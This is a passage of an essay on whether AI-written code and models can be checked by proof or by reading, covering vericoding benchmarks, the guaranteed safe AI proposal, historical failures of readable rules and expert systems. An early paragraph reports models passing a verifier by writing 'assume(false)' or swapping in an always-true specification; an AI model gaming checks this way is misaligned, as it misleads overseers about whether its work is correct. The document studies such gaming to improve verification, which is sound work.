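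Verifying a program by hand takes much more work than writing it, so most software has never been proved correct. AI could change this. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs and prove that they met the specifications. If the verifier rejected an attempt, the model was given the error messages and tried again, usually with a limit of five attempts in total. Together, the nine models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded.

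Those models are now more than a year old, and most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code. Progress has been fast on an easier task, adding missing hints to existing programs. The best success rate on one set of 782 programs rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in 2025. By June 2026, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) had reached 92.7% in *AxDafny* with a system that repairs its proofs using the verifier's feedback.

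The models in Bursuc and colleagues' study also produced code that could pass the verifier without meeting the original specification. One trick was to write "assume(false)", which tells the verifier to accept a contradiction, from which it can prove anything. Another was to replace the specification with one that is always true. A program can easily block both by searching for the forbidden phrase and preventing changes to the specification.

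Bad specifications were harder to deal with. The researchers read a small sample of the successful solutions and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. A model could satisfy a weak specification with a trivial program, and no check for cheating would catch this because the program met the specification.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show that a high verification rate can mean little. They reproduced an earlier system for writing verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it on a standard set of programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had an "ensures" line. For the rest, Dafny had proved things such as that the program would finish, but nothing about whether its answers were right. The earlier system included example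 answers, but Dafny assumed they were correct instead of proving them.

Only 1.9% had an "ensures" line that referred to a separately written specification. This figure exaggerates the problem, because an "ensures" line can be good without referring to a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of using a single verification rate as a measure, not the earlier system, whose designers had never asked for such lines.

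Their own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed tests that the system hadn't been given, most likely because the specifications didn't fully capture the problems. In one of their examples, the specification for finding the highest number in a list requires only that the result be zero or more, so a program that always returns 0 passes.

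Another risk is that a model asked to write the specification after seeing the code may copy the code's mistakes into it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this with incorrect programs. Only about a quarter of them received a valid specification that matched the original requirements. Some received a specification they could pass, mostly because the faulty code had misled the model. This explained 82% of such cases for GPT-5.5. A specification that repeats the program's mistake is worse than none, because the proof then makes the mistake look deliberate.

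A smaller model had trouble writing even single claims about a program's state. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), claims written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.89 for valid syntax but only 0.26 for completeness, which measures how well the claims reject faulty versions of a program. A typical weak claim was that the length of a list is at least zero.

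People can test a specification like a program. Vempaty and colleagues describe a check that runs the specification on answers already known to be right or wrong. If a specification for the highest number in [5, 3, 7] accepts 8, it needs another line requiring the answer to be in the list. *AfterVibe* (2026) reports that in one recent benchmark, running specifications this way caught errors that a language model acting as a judge had missed. This check shares a weakness of program tests, because someone has to think of the wrong answer first, but a wrong answer is often easier to imagine than a flaw in a long program.

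The most impressive result so far is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. According to kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers*, ten AI agents built it and proved it correct without human help. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives the theorem, which in simplified form is

decompress(compress(data)) = data

for every compression level and any data smaller than one gibibyte. By June, a newer version of the theorem had replaced this fixed limit with one that the user chooses. Nobody needs to read the code to be confident that compressing a file won't corrupt it.

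The theorem doesn't guarantee that the files get smaller. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The agents' version also passed zlib's ordinary test suite, which is some evidence that it does shrink files. The theorem also doesn't cover files that the compressor didn't produce, such as a damaged or malicious download. A programmer who later examined lean-zip found bugs, including one in the runtime, the supporting software on which every Lean program depends. As in Fonseca and colleagues' study, that bug was in code that the proof didn't cover.

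Much larger AI-written programs have no such proof. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) discusses a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents built in two weeks for under $20,000. Nobody was verifying the compiler when de Moura wrote the post in February.

For code with a clear purpose, I think proof can replace most of the reading. A person who wants the highest number in a list can read two "ensures" lines, which state what the result must satisfy, and ignore the loop. Proof saves less reading when the purpose is hard to state. Bursuc and colleagues note that some specifications repeat the algorithm, and those are no easier to read than the program.

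### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying the same method to AI systems that act in the world. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that people can check.

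In the most ambitious version of replacing reading with proof, the AI itself doesn't have to be readable. It could be a huge neural network that submits each plan with a proof that the plan meets the specification. People would rely on the proof checker instead of trying to understand the network.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, so a strong guarantee about the physical world would need an accurate model and precise measurements of the starting conditions. The dangers that worry people most, such as an AI helping to design a pathogen, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model in enough detail.

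Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it is cautious. In the braking car example, engineers could let friction be anything between 0.4 and 0.7 instead of assuming dry roads. At 28 metres per second the car might then need up to 128 metres to stop, so they would make it brake at that distance. The guarantee would then cover rain as well as sunshine, and nobody would have to predict the weather. But the car would often brake earlier than it needs to, and the guarantee would still fail on ice.

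This is a good reply for machines with well-understood physics, but it is less convincing for harms that work through people. Engineers can measure a lower limit on friction, but nobody knows what range of human reactions to an AI's message a proof should assume. The range would have to be wide enough to be safe and still narrow enough to let the AI send anything. The proposal therefore depends on whether people can build a trustworthy model of much more of the world, which is a separate problem from proving things about it.

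Working examples of the proposal are still small. One set of problems in the 2026 verification competition combines a controller, a model of the system it controls and a safety condition that must hold throughout a bounded range of states. The set has nine standard control tasks, and the state in each can be described with only two to six numbers.

Delgrange's paper presents a vision for future research in which agents learn models that a verifier can analyse. One method it builds on, safe policy improvement, lets an agent change its behaviour only if the change would be an improvement under every model that fits the data so far, so the agent doesn't have to know which model is right. But the method needs a lot of data and has worked mainly on problems small enough to list every situation in a table.

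### Checked and understood

The gaps are smallest in mathematics, because a theorem is its own specification and doesn't depend on physical conditions such as friction. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was in Lean a day after the models found it, and OpenAI released both the original and the Lean version with its post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

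Anyone who wants to know whether the conjecture is true can have a computer check the Lean proof instead of following it themselves. People still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, to make sure they match the problem posed in 1991. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how machine checking relieves a "trust bottleneck", because mathematicians can build on work by people they have never met without checking every step themselves.

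But mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, so that they can use the idea elsewhere, and they can't learn that from a kernel accepting the proof. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. It always finishes in time proportional to the network's size, a goal computer scientists had pursued for decades. As Scott Aaronson reported in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified what the model had produced.

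A proof checker could in principle have done the first of those jobs. The other two were for people who want to teach the algorithm, improve it or adapt it to a different problem.

Engineers need the same kind of understanding when something changes. If the braking car gets heavier or its tyres wear down, the old proof no longer applies. An engineer who understands the tree can work out which threshold to raise and run the four checks again. If nobody has read the program and engineers have only its certificate, they must ask the AI for a new program and proof, then decide again whether the specification covers everything that matters.

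## When have readable rules and formulas misled the people who used them?

Governments, banks and hospitals used simple rules to make decisions long before AI could produce such rules. The four rules in this section caused harm or lasting controversy, although a trained person could have followed each of them. People wrote them or fitted them with ordinary statistics, without automatic search, but anyone who relied on them had the same job as someone overseeing a formula from a machine.

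### Robodebt and the missing fortnights

Robodebt, as it is popularly known, was a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it thought people should not have received. A computer spread the pay that a person's employer had reported to the tax office evenly over the period the employer had given. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, and the person didn't supply evidence to the contrary, the government demanded the apparent overpayment back.

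Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job, earns nothing for the next 13 and claims a benefit. In this simplified example, the benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150. Her employer reports only that she earned $26,000 in the financial year, so averaging treats her as having earned $1,000 every fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
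|---|---|---|
| Real income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on her real income | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not claimed | $75 |
| False debt | – | $425 |

The false debt comes to $5,525, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises it to about $6,078. The yearly total is correct, but Australian law bases each payment on what a person earned in that fortnight. The payments are meant to support people when they have little or no income.

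A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, later investigated. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), government lawyers warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way the government assessed income would not change. The people who received the demands couldn't check the calculation because the notices didn't explain it.

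The results of a 2015 pilot were also a warning. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the commission's finding that, if the full scheme had similar results, 60% of its reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Staff had previously used mismatches with tax records to choose about 20,000 files a year for a person to check. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

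Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed data for the commission, warned about averaging in 2017. The flaw was so basic that, he told ANU Reporter, he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, examined the rules and concluded in April 2017 that they met the legal requirements. Officials had first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him and then handed it over with a false explanation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

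Members of an appeals tribunal also cancelled individual debts because an average can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases and kept using the rule for everyone else. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after two people took their cases to the Federal Court. The government later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

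A neural network would not have solved the main problem. Someone who earns $1,000 in each of 26 fortnights has the same yearly total as the woman in the example, so no model could distinguish them using only that total. A neural network might have been better at choosing which files a person should check, but its prediction would not have proved that anyone owed money.

### A formula that experts disliked and kept using

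Australian officials hid the flaw in their rule. In banking, specialists complained openly about a flawed formula and used it anyway.

The formula helped banks value collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. To create a CDO, a bank pools loans or bonds and divides the pool into slices that it sells to investors. The bottom slice takes the first losses, and the top slice loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults. The risk to the top slice therefore depends on whether borrowers tend to default at the same time.

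The Gaussian copula calculates this risk from each borrower's chance of default and a correlation, a number that describes how closely the borrowers' fortunes are linked. For example, a pool might hold two loans that each have a 10% chance of default, with a top slice that loses money only if both default.

| Correlation | Chance that both loans fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 2.2% |
| 0.9 | 6.9% |
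| 1 | 10% |

The most important assumption is in plain view, since nobody can use the formula without choosing a correlation.

In the popular account, the formula misled the banks. Salmon (2009), in *Recipe for Disaster*, wrote that it made people so much money that they largely ignored warnings about its limits, and that managers didn't understand the specialists' arguments. MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, checked this account against 114 interviews, 29 of them with "quants", the people who build financial models. They interviewed eight of the quants before the crisis began in 2007, so hindsight could not have affected those answers.

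The companion article, *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (2013), reports that five of those eight gave an opinion of the formula. Four were critical, including some who had helped develop it, and the fifth admitted that it underestimated extreme events. All five complained that the formula assumes one correlation for the whole pool, but people had to enter a different correlation for each slice of a single pool to match the prices at which the slices were trading.

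Traders kept using the Gaussian copula partly because of their bonuses. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal for $100 million and the model values it at $95 million. If the bank's accountants accept the model, the trader can count the $5 million as profit that day and earn a bonus on it. Otherwise the bank might spread the profit over the ten years, at $500,000 a year, and most traders would leave before all of it was recorded. Accountants and auditors trusted the Gaussian copula because it was the market standard.

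Risk controllers also used the standard formula to check whether a trader had hedged a deal by making other trades to offset its risks. A trader with a better model would have chosen different hedges, which the risk controllers would have thought were wrong. The trader could also have lost money for years while the rest of the market kept pricing with the old formula. Even J.P. Morgan, whose quants developed the standard version, only began using it internally about a year later, because everyone else was using it.

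According to MacKenzie and Spears, the traders who used the formula this way lost a lot of money in the crisis, but not enough to bring down a global bank. Most of the ruinous losses came from CDOs built out of mortgage investments, which lost Citigroup $34 billion and the insurer AIG $33 billion. The formula mattered there because credit rating agencies used versions of it to decide how safe each slice of these CDOs was.

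In 2001 the rating agency Standard & Poor's chose a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage investments of the same type, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry. It had little data to support this choice. If the true correlation had been 0.9, the top slice in the two-loan example would have been about three times as likely to lose money as the agency's figure implied. The agencies also estimated the chance of default using data from years when house prices rose almost continuously.

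Anyone could download Standard & Poor's model, and bankers took advantage of it. Two interviewees described using optimisation programs to find the highest-paying pools in which a large slice would still earn the top rating, AAA. Investments that pay more are usually the ones the market considers riskier, so these programs were in effect searching for risks that the rating model missed. AlphaEvolve similarly exploited flaws in mathematical scores. MacKenzie and Spears conclude that well-informed people knowingly exploited the models, rather than believing them uncritically.

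An opaque rating model would have been harder to study, but bankers could still have gamed it by submitting trial pools and looking at the ratings. A neural network trained on the same records of good years would probably have underestimated the danger too. Goldman Sachs, which came through the crisis almost unharmed, modeled these CDOs using market prices instead of past defaults. MacKenzie and Spears suggest that this may partly explain why the bank got out of the market in time. If they are right, the choice of data mattered more than the readability of the formula.

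### Arkansas and the wrong version of an algorithm

In Arkansas, the fault was in software that didn't match the rule it was supposed to follow. Nurses there used to decide how many hours of home care the state would give elderly and disabled people. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that the state replaced their judgement with an algorithm in January 2016. The algorithm used about 60 answers from a questionnaire to sort people into categories, each assigned a number of hours.

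The algorithm fills about 20 printed pages, and an expert can work through it by hand, but patients hadn't seen it, and the nurses who filled in the questionnaire couldn't explain its results. Some patients sued, and Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* records their allegation that the change had cut their care by an average of 43%.

In court during the first of these lawsuits, a lawyer for the patients asked Brant Fries, a professor who had helped design the algorithm, to work out one plaintiff's category. Fries looked through her answers, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The Markup (2020) reports that the software's supplier had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people.

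The company had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes. Fries estimated that the omission hurt about 19% of recipients, but he didn't regard it as an error, and New York used the same version. The company acknowledged that the cerebral palsy problem was a coding mistake.

To find the coding mistake, someone had to compare the algorithm on paper with what the software did, because reading the algorithm alone could not have revealed it. Engineers can test a black box the same way if they have a trusted copy to compare it with, but no expert witness could work out a neural network's answer by hand during a court hearing.

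In University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, Fries agrees that most people can't easily understand the algorithm but says this isn't a problem, because "my washing machine isn't simple" either. The comparison is weak because the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean, but a patient whose care drops from 56 hours a week to 32 can't tell whether the algorithm made a mistake. At one point before the first ruling, 196 people had appealed their cuts and only nine had won.

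In May 2018, a state judge barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the algorithm because the public notice hadn't described how important the change was, according to the department. The courts didn't decide whether the algorithm was accurate. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that a federal official told the state it could not go back to letting nurses use their discretion.

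The state then adopted a technically simpler system. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, written by advocates who had fought the old algorithm, reports that the new system classified 30% of the people on the program as ineligible for any care. A simpler rule is easier to check, but it isn't necessarily less harsh or more accurate. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle another lawsuit over home-care cuts (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023).

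### A race term in a kidney equation

Doctors estimate how well a person's kidneys work from the amount of creatinine in the blood. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. From 1999, widely used equations included a term that raised the estimate for Black patients. In the 2009 version, the equation for a man with a high creatinine level c was

kidney function = 141 × (c/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if he is Black)

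The result describes how fast the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size. A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7 milligrams per decilitre would get 18.0 if he was white and 20.8 if he was Black. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their result falls to 20, so only the white man could start.

The term came from the studies behind the equations, in which Black participants had better kidney function on average than other participants with the same creatinine level. The researchers who developed the 1999 equation suggested that a difference in average muscle mass might explain this. But the equation applied the average difference between the two groups to every individual, according to the race on a form, without using any measurement of that person's muscle mass.

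All of this was public, and laboratories often printed two results side by side, one labelled for African American patients. The race term stayed in use for two decades partly because it improved the fit to the study data, which made it look like a finding rather than a choice. A hospital that dropped the term would also have reported different numbers from its neighbours. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped it in 2017. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race, which gives both men in the example a result of 19.1.

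Removing the term still left errors in the estimates. The developers of the new equation compared both equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The old one typically overestimated kidney function by 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in other patients. The new one typically underestimated it by 3.6 units in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in other patients. Doctors therefore had to decide which errors did more harm, and they could not determine that by reading the equation. The task force also recommended wider use of a second blood test, for a protein called cystatin C, because combining the two tests gives better estimates.

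A neural network trained on the same records, including race, would probably have learned a similar adjustment. A tester could have found it by changing a patient's recorded race and running the network again, the same test that would have exposed the asthma effect. But the adjustment might have varied from patient to patient, and critics would have had no single number like 1.159 to argue about.

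### Why did visible faults last so long?

Someone had usually noticed the fault long before the rule changed, so a failure to notice mistakes doesn't explain most of these delays. In the laboratory, that failure was often why people trusted a readable model.

| Rule | Early warning or objection | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government lawyers, 2014 | Ended in 2019 |
| Gaussian copula | Quants and the trade press, by 2005 | Adjusted after the crisis, but still the standard in 2013 |
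| Arkansas algorithm | Patients' complaints, 2016 | Barred in 2018 |
| Race term | One hospital dropped it, 2017 | Replaced in 2021 |

These rules misled people for different reasons, and reading a rule helps with some of them more than others. Robodebt relied on a false assumption, which anyone who saw the rule could have checked against a few payslips. The race term was also visible, but judging it required medical evidence and a decision about fairness.

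The problem with the rating agencies' models was a badly chosen target. Investors wanted safe investments, but many of their rules referred only to ratings, so banks built whatever investments would earn good ratings. Studying the model closely made this worse by helping people find pools that the model overrated. In Arkansas the problem was an implementation error, which people find by testing the software against the rule.

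Some of these faults persisted because people had incentives to ignore them. Australian officials had promised the government large savings, and bankers stood to lose bonuses. A clearer formula changes little for people in that position, because they already know what is wrong with it. It can help to give the rule to outsiders who lose nothing by reporting a fault.

### Did readability help people prove the faults?

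Defenders of readable models can reply that these cases support their argument. In Australia, the legal objection to Robodebt fits in one sentence: an average can't show what a person earned in a given fortnight. If a neural network had produced the debts, lawyers might have needed thousands of case files to show that it was unreliable, and the government could have defended each debt separately. Fries could check a patient's category by hand, and doctors could debate a single coefficient.

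Missouri provides the best evidence for this reply, because people there found the problem before it hurt anyone. According to Tech Policy Press, the state published a draft of its own home-care algorithm in 2018, and outside experts worked out that it would cut off more than half of the people already receiving care. After they and other advocates raised this with the state, the final version removed far fewer.

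That success depended on publication. Idaho also used a formula to set home-care budgets, but refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. After a lawsuit in 2012, the court heard that the state had built the formula on deeply flawed data and had thrown most of the data away. Until then, the people whose budgets it had cut could not challenge the formula, however simple it was.

Outsiders can also find faults in a model without reading it, if they have the right data. The National Health Law Program notes that a 2019 study found racial bias in a health care algorithm because the researchers had access to the method behind its data. The Missouri experts' main finding was a count of how many people would lose care. They could have made the same count for a neural network by running it on the same records.

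The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that when governments automate decisions, they explain the process in plain language, give people a clear way to seek a review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The Ombudsman's mistake suggests that the experts also need to see the legal advice and the results of any pilot.

Readability seems to have made these faults easier to prove, but it did much less to make anyone act on them. The Australian government's lawyers saw what was wrong with the scheme from its description alone, yet it lasted until 2019.

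### What a list of scandals leaves out

Four failures can't show that readable rules fail more often than black boxes. People find faults in readable rules more easily, and journalists can explain those faults in a paragraph, so readable rules will be overrepresented in any list of known failures.

Suppose governments use 100 readable rules and 100 black boxes, and 20 of each have a serious fault. If people discover 15 of the faulty rules but only five of the faulty black boxes, the public record will contain three times as many scandals about readable rules, even though both kinds are equally unreliable. The record also leaves out successes. Few people outside Missouri, for example, have heard of its draft algorithm, because the worst cuts never happened.

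A fair comparison would start with a random sample of both kinds of system, including ones nobody has complained about. Auditors would then check each system's decisions against evidence it hadn't used, such as payslips or a doctor's independent assessment, and count the faults.

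## Does readability survive when a model covers a large part of the world?

The Robodebt rule would fit on a postcard, and the Arkansas algorithm filled only about 20 printed pages. A readable model of medicine or of a national economy would be far longer. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tried to build large models out of readable parts. Their programs, called expert systems, reasoned with hundreds or thousands of if-then rules written with the help of specialists.

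### Rules that left out their reasons

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. One of its rules was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he knew what all the words meant but "couldn't understand why the rule was correct".

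MYCIN's rule didn't include the reason for it, which is that tetracycline settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Without that reason, a doctor can't tell whether breaking the rule would stain a child's teeth or kill the child. A doctor who knows it might break the rule when a child has a dangerous infection that no other drug would treat.

MYCIN could explain its reasoning up to a point. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. Each time the user types WHY, MYCIN displays the next rule in its chain of reasoning, until it reaches one that links steroids to *E. coli* and two other bacteria. MYCIN can't explain that link because nobody had recorded the reason for it, which is that steroids weaken the immune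 system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can start an infection.

Some of the missing knowledge was in the order of the clauses. One MYCIN rule checked whether the patient was over 17 and then whether the patient was an alcoholic. The age check came first to stop MYCIN from asking about a small child's drinking. Swapping the two clauses would have left the logic the same, but the program would have asked the question. A reader would see two conditions that both looked like medical evidence.

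Clancey wrote a program that supplied some of the reasons behind the rules. It related 40 rules about bacterial meningitis to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. But an explanation has no natural stopping point, and a full one for the tetracycline rule would soon involve the chemistry of bonding. Clancey's team also found that doctors very often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed.

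An automatic search would leave the same gap. If it found the tetracycline rule in hospital records, those records might contain no data on bones or teeth, and there might be no specialist to ask.

Clancey later came to think that a representation's transparency depends on the practices of the people who use it, and that no representation is a "glass box" by itself. He wrote that if he could start again, he would challenge medical students to make MYCIN fail on new cases from the clinic and explain why. The apartment researchers found their best test case in much the same way.

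### XCON's 6,200 rules

XCON, another expert system, worked out which components belonged in each order for a VAX computer. Its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy, and it saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

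XCON also became very hard to maintain. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that it grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed well, but each change was harder than the last, and DEC developed a new rule language for XCON's successor.

Changing half of the 6,200 rules each year meant changing 3,100, or about 60 a week. A maintainer could read 60 rules in a morning, but working out how each change would affect the other rules was harder. Most of the roughly 19 million possible pairs of rules did not interact, but someone had to know which ones did.

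Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) explain in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that DEC's product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain. DEC divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise. Overseeing the whole system had come to require an organisation, even though any single rule was still readable.

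Wright and colleagues had a similar problem at the telephone company AT&T, where some products changed almost as fast as DEC's. They wrote their product knowledge in a language so limited that it had no general way to express "or" or "not". This restriction let a computer check new entries for contradictions with the old ones. Engineers and business staff could understand the entries with a little help, and a product expert often joined the team's inspection sessions.

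This is the team's own account of its system, but it agrees with the results on machine checking, where restricted languages also made models easier to check. AT&T could also check against its engineering drawings, which were the official record of allowed configurations, while someone modelling an economy has no such record.

### Can people keep up with AI-written code?

XCON's maintainers had to understand about 60 changed rules a week, while programmers who use AI can receive thousands of new lines of code a day. For example, Anthropic's agents took two weeks to write the 100,000-line C compiler that de Moura discussed in February 2026.

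If a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, reading the compiler once would take 500 hours, or twelve and a half working weeks. Six or seven people would have to read full time to keep up with the agents, and each would know about a seventh of the program. Faults that arise between the parts, like the ones XCON's maintainers had to worry about, would be the easiest to miss.

Most people in the 2026 survey of AI-assisted programmers didn't try to read all the code. Those who do read it can still be fooled, as the students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were.

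The students judged short programs, though, and the survey covered habits. Neither study measured how well a professional team understands a large system that AI has been writing for months. The evidence shows that reading every line is unrealistic, but it doesn't show how much a team could understand by reading selectively.

Programmers have always read code selectively. They use a sorting routine by relying on its description, without reading its code. The same approach could work for AI-written systems if each module has a short description and evidence that the code matches it, such as a proof or a demanding set of tests. An AI could also summarise the code, but Rudin's objection to explanations of black boxes also applies to such summaries.

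### A proposal for a readable world model

Some alignment researchers hope for a readable model on a much larger scale. The guaranteed safe AI proposal depends on a world model that people can trust. In *Research Agenda* (2025), Thane Ruthenis proposes building a powerful world model in a symbolic language, without attaching it to an AI that acts on its own. People could search it for knowledge they need, such as how to make AI safe. The process that builds the model could be completely opaque, since only the output has to be symbolic.

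Ruthenis argues that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand bodies, economies and large programs. They do this by breaking each into parts, as when they divide a body into organs, tissues and cells, and understanding the whole in terms of the parts. Each step is simple for someone who has taken the earlier ones. Ruthenis infers that the world itself must have this structure, because otherwise the method wouldn't work so well.

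Ruthenis next argues that a search for the shortest description would find the same structure. Suppose a table lists stopping distances for 1,000 models of car at 40 speeds each, which is 40,000 numbers. If every car obeys a law of the form d = av + bv², we can replace the table with one short line for the law and 2,000 numbers, the constants a and b for each car. The law saves space because it captures what the cars have in common. Ruthenis expects the shortest description of a large and varied body of data to store every shared pattern once, at the level where it belongs.

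But the shortest description might be in a notation that no person understands. Ruthenis proposes measuring length in a language people know, such as Python. The search could still produce its own notation, but it would have to define that notation in Python, and the definition would count towards the total length. Defining it with a neural network would add every weight to that total, so the shortest definitions should form a chain of simple steps. A reader who met a strange term could trace it back to ordinary Python and then work forwards again. Ruthenis compares the task to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

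Ruthenis also attributes the poor record of symbolic AI to how earlier systems searched. They moved from one symbolic structure to a slightly better one, which is slow. A process that has to be symbolic only in its output can search in any way. If Ruthenis is right about how people think, human brains show that models of this kind can be built with reasonable resources.

Nobody knows how to build the process yet. It would need many examples to learn a concept, but it would already need to have the concept to recognise the examples. Ruthenis calls work on this part of the problem "basically greenfield". One researcher replied that the agenda needs a revolution in program synthesis, a field that has used neural networks and hierarchical representations for years. Ruthenis hopes to get round the difficulty with different mathematics.

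Even if the process worked, a short program might not be readable. Here are two lines of Python that do the same calculation:

```
d=v+v*v/14
stopping_distance=speed+speed*speed/14
```

The first has 10 characters and the second has 38, so a search that counts characters will discard the names that help a reader. If it counts symbols instead, long names aren't penalized, but nothing makes the search choose the right ones, so Wentworth's doubts about labels apply again. Ruthenis expects some of this trouble, which programmers call code golf, and thinks practical adjustments can fix it.

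The chain of definitions could also be very long. If a term depends on 200 earlier definitions and each takes ten minutes to learn, a reader needs about 33 hours to understand it. Physics students put up with this, but they have teachers, exercises and textbooks that people have spent decades improving.

### Is the world to blame?

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued that the search for a more readable kind of AI was probably a distraction. 1a3orn thinks language models are opaque mostly because of their subject matter, not because of the huge grids of numbers that many people blame. People write about a vast range of real and imaginary things, so a model that predicts their writing well has to represent all of them in some form.

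1a3orn considers it obvious that no other kind of model would be simpler if it predicted text as well as GPT-4, then the leading language model. 1a3orn also defends the grids of numbers in neural networks, noting that researchers had already found a neuron that responds to Pokémon and another that responds to Catholicism, and had redirected a maze-solving network by changing a single internal value. Brain cells, the other known basis for general intelligence, would be much harder to study, 1a3orn argues, because they fire at different times and nobody can copy their settings from a file.

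The prediction is hard to check, since nobody has built a symbolic model that predicts text that well. It also overlaps with Ruthenis's view. 1a3orn predicts "great initial interpretive difficulty", and Ruthenis expects a reader to face something like a vast codebase and a new physics. They disagree about whether a symbolic model would give the reader a better place to start.

The argument from subject matter is strongest for plain facts. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) asked whether the source code of a general AI would contain facts like "tires are usually black". Either people would have to write an enormous, complicated program that included such facts, or the program would have to learn them and store them somewhere else. The learning program could be short and clear, but the one that produced GPT-3 was too, and GPT-3 is still hard to read.

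Compression doesn't make a model of a large part of the world short enough to read. A law can replace 40,000 stopping distances because the distances follow a pattern. The colour of tyres may follow from the chemistry of rubber, but most street names, surnames and football results don't follow from anything much shorter than a list. If a model contained a billion such facts, reading one every second for eight hours a day would take about 95 years.

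Even so, a person may not have to read a whole model to check one part of it. Other participants in the debate point to large simulators that people built and still use, such as the Unity game engine; Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which models the spread of epidemics. No one person may understand all of Unity, but programmers can find the part that handles collisions and change it.

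This is good evidence that a model can be large and still be useful to people. But engineers designed these simulators for other engineers, with names and documentation, and each simulator covers a subject that people already understood fairly well. A program compressed by an automatic search would lack names and documentation unless the search was made to supply them. It would also need to cover subjects for which people have no established vocabulary, such as how a good speechwriter chooses words.

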